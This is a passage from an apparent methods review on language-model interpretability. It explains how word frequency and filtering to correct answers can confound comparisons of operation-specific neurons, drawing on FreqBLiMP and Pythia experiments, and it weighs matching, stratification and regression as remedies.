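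A control experiment shows that the method can detect a real difference in operation. The researchers trained small transformers on prompts that began with a cue either to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, separate ablations had shown that copying depended on attention and recall from the table depended on MLPs. Connections specific to one operation's circuit didn't help with the other at all.

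In the Pythia models, 62% to 68% of MLP neurons had input values, measured before the nonlinear function, that differed significantly between frequency bands, compared with 1% expected by chance. Many of these differences may be tiny, but an experimenter who compares common entities under one operation with rare entities under another could find thousands of neurons that appear operation-selective. If the experimenter finds different neurons for common and rare entities, it is worth ablating each set on the other group's prompts before concluding that the model handles the groups differently.

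The prediction also settled earlier for common words (61% to 72% of the way through the network) than for rare words (78% to 90%). If the entities for one operation are rarer, the neurons involved in its answers might be in later layers for that reason alone.

### Grammatical contrasts with rarer words

Copying is the same task whatever the words are. To see whether frequency matters more for some operations than others, we can turn to a larger set of tasks. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, rebuilt all 67 grammatical contrasts in BLiMP with nouns, verbs and adjectives from three frequency ranges:

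| Range | Occurrences per million words | Example of an acceptable and an unacceptable verb |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 3–316 | Andrea isn't avoided / responded by Irene |
| Rare | 0.25–1.6 | All fitters are lauded / toiled by most laymen |
| Rarest | 0.016–0.16 | These enterprisers were lugged / lolled by the gasman |

A model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability than the unacceptable one. In seven models without instruction tuning, average accuracy fell from 77.5% with common words to 76.0% with the rarest, and no model lost more than 2.6 points. Rare words made the sentences much less probable, but they lower the probability of both sentences in a pair, so most of this effect cancels out.

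The average change is small, but the changes differ widely between contrasts. Accuracy fell by 14.1 points on one kind of passive (shown in the table) and rose by 9.1 points on subject–verb agreement across a misleading noun in a relative clause. White and Arase point out that the passive requires knowledge of the particular verb, such as whether one can "loll" something. Agreement is visible in the form of the words, and rare words may even help by removing familiar but misleading phrases. These differences are in the models' answers, not their activations, but they show that frequency can affect one operation quite differently from another.

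The average acceptable sentence had about eight words in every range, but 9.7 tokens with common words and 14.0 with the rarest. White and Arase therefore paired sentences from the two ranges that had similar token counts:

| Comparison | Fall in accuracy | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1.5 points | 100% |
| Token counts within one of each other | 2.4 points | 33.6% |
| Equal token counts | 2.7 points | 20.7% |

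Length therefore doesn't explain the fall. But exact matching discarded almost four fifths of the data, which makes standard errors about 2.2 times as large. It also changed the mix of sentences by favouring rare words that take few tokens and common sentences that take many. The increase from 1.5 to 2.7 points could come from removing the effect of length or from the changed mix. White and Arase treat the matched result as a check, not as a better estimate of the effect of frequency.

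### What keeping only correct answers removes

Liu and colleagues selected relation units using questions that the model answered correctly, and Nikankin and colleagues filtered their arithmetic prompts in the same way. This filtering is useful because a model that gets Bhutan's currency wrong may not have recognised Bhutan or understood the question, so its activations may be weak evidence about either. Ablation experiments also need questions that the model answers correctly before the ablation, so that a loss of accuracy can be detected.

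Filtering out wrong answers unbalances the table because the model's mistakes are not spread evenly over it. Suppose the table has ten common and ten rare countries, and the model knows all their capitals but only the currencies of the ten common countries and two of the rare ones. The filter removes eight of the 40 prompts, all about the currencies of rare countries. Half of the capital questions are then about common countries, compared with ten of the twelve remaining currency questions.

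Consider two neurons. The frequency neuron has an activation of 4 for common countries and 1 for rare ones, whatever the question. The currency neuron has an activation of 4 when the model successfully retrieves a currency and 1 otherwise. The table shows how much higher each neuron's average is on currency questions than on capital questions:

| Prompts included | Frequency neuron | Currency neuron |
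|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 0 | 1.8 |
| The 32 correct answers | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Both questions for the 12 countries with two correct answers | 0 | 3.0 |

On the questions the model answers correctly, the frequency neuron averages 2.5 for capitals and 3.5 for currencies, so it appears selective for currency questions. The original design was fully crossed, but filtering out wrong answers made operation and frequency vary together again.

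Accuracy can differ enough with word frequency that filtering out wrong answers changes the balance of common and rare words. The smallest Pythia model copied the right word on 30% of prompts in the low-frequency band and 67% in the very high band, so a filter would keep more than twice as many prompts with very common words. In FreqBLiMP, the effect would differ between operations. If each operation started with equal numbers of pairs with common words and pairs with the rarest words, the rarest words would make up about 45% of the passive pairs and 53% of the agreement pairs after filtering.

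One remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to keep an entity only if the model answers every question about it correctly. Elhelo and colleagues similarly kept only facts that the model recalled well in all formats. This restores a complete table, but ten of the twelve remaining countries are common, so the result may not hold for rare ones. The rule also becomes stricter with each added operation. If the model succeeds on 80% of entities for each of four operations, and its successes are independent, only 41% of entities remain. In practice more would remain, because a model that answers one question about a country correctly is probably more likely to answer others correctly, but the remaining entities would then be mostly well-known ones.

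Another remedy is to report results both with and without the filter. The frequency neuron's preference appears only with the filter, which is a warning sign. The currency neuron prefers currency questions either way, but the difference is smaller without the filter, which reveals that the neuron is inactive for eight of the countries. With correct answers only, it would seem to respond to every question about currency. Arora, Liu and colleagues kept their table complete by including all the month prompts when they decomposed the model's states, even though the model's first choice was often wrong.

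White and Arase did something similar with human judgments. Three native speakers judged a sample of the sentence pairs. For this comparison, White and Arase measured accuracy by asking the models whether each sentence was acceptable. In the contrasts selected because models did worse with rare words, accuracy fell by 6.7 points from common words to the rarest across all the sampled pairs, and by 4.2 points across only the pairs for which at least two speakers chose the intended sentence. Unclear sentences therefore seem to explain part of the fall. But the filter kept different proportions of pairs in each frequency range, so White and Arase don't treat the smaller figure as a controlled estimate.

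Including solved examples in the prompt may also reduce the number of wrong answers that need filtering. Adding two to the copying prompts improved accuracy and narrowed the gap between bands in the three largest Pythia models. In factual prompts, however, solved examples can introduce repetition effects.

### Matching, stratifying and regression

Matching means choosing entities or words so that the compared groups have the same frequencies. It requires no assumption about how activation depends on frequency, but it needs enough words of similar frequency in every group. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their experiment with subject–verb agreement, they needed nouns whose singular and plural are both single tokens, and the very low frequency band had none. They assigned each noun to a band by its singular form, and the plurals were typically about one band rarer. A neuron that responds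 more to plural subjects in such prompts might therefore be responding to their lower frequency.

For some operations, hardly any rare words are available. One FreqBLiMP contrast depends on a small set of predicates that can follow "there". In the rarest range, none of the predicates in the acceptable sentences had the intended frequency, compared with 74% in the unacceptable ones. White and Arase filled the gaps with the available predicates closest in frequency, which were presumably more common. A model that scored sentences only by how common their words are would then tend to choose the acceptable sentence.

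Stratifying keeps more of the data. The experimenter divides the prompts into frequency bands, compares the operations within each band, and averages the differences using the same weights for all operations. In the filter example, the frequency neuron has the same average for capitals and currencies among common countries, and also among rare ones, so its false preference disappears. This works even if the model gives only two correct answers about the currencies of rare countries, although the estimate for that band would be noisy. If it gave none, the operations could be compared only for common countries.

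Stratifying can also show that an association exists only between groups. When Bayat Makou and colleagues pooled the five models, the correlation between a circuit's size and the share of its connections common to all conditions was 0.96, but within single models it averaged 0.01.

The bands must be narrow, because frequency can still differ between operations inside a band. The common range in FreqBLiMP spans a factor of 100, so one operation's words could be much more common than another's even within that range. But narrower bands contain fewer words. When Bayat Makou and colleagues chose the number of bands, using four would have allowed frequencies to differ by a factor of 4.7 within a band, and using six would have left only 513 words in the smallest band.

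Regression uses every prompt and includes the logarithm of frequency as a covariate, as it can with prompt length. However, it gives an answer even when the data can't support one. Suppose one operation has entities that occur 1 and 3 times per million words, and another has entities that occur 30 and 100 times. A neuron's activation is 1 for entities rarer than 10 per million and 4 for more common ones. Within each operation, its activation doesn't change with frequency, so the regression estimates that frequency has no effect and attributes the whole difference of 3 to the operation. Matching the entities by frequency would have been impossible, because no two have similar frequencies.

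Regression with a single slope also fails when frequency affects operations differently. In FreqBLiMP, the effect of frequency is −14.1 points on the passive and +9.1 points on agreement, which average to −2.5. Subtracting this average from both would leave −11.6 and +11.6, so almost all of the effect would remain. A separate slope for each operation would solve this, but the difference between operations would then depend on the frequency at which one compares them.

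All three methods also depend on which frequencies are counted. White and Arase used general estimates of word frequency, which may not match the frequencies in a model's training text. Word counts also don't show how often two words occur together. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier work in which models formed linear representations of a factual relation only if its subject and object occurred together often enough in training. Two countries could be equally common in the training text while one occurs much more often with its capital and the other with its currency. A neuron that responds to familiar combinations would then show an interaction between operation and entity, even if every word were matched for frequency. For models with public training data, such as Pythia, researchers could count these combinations directly.
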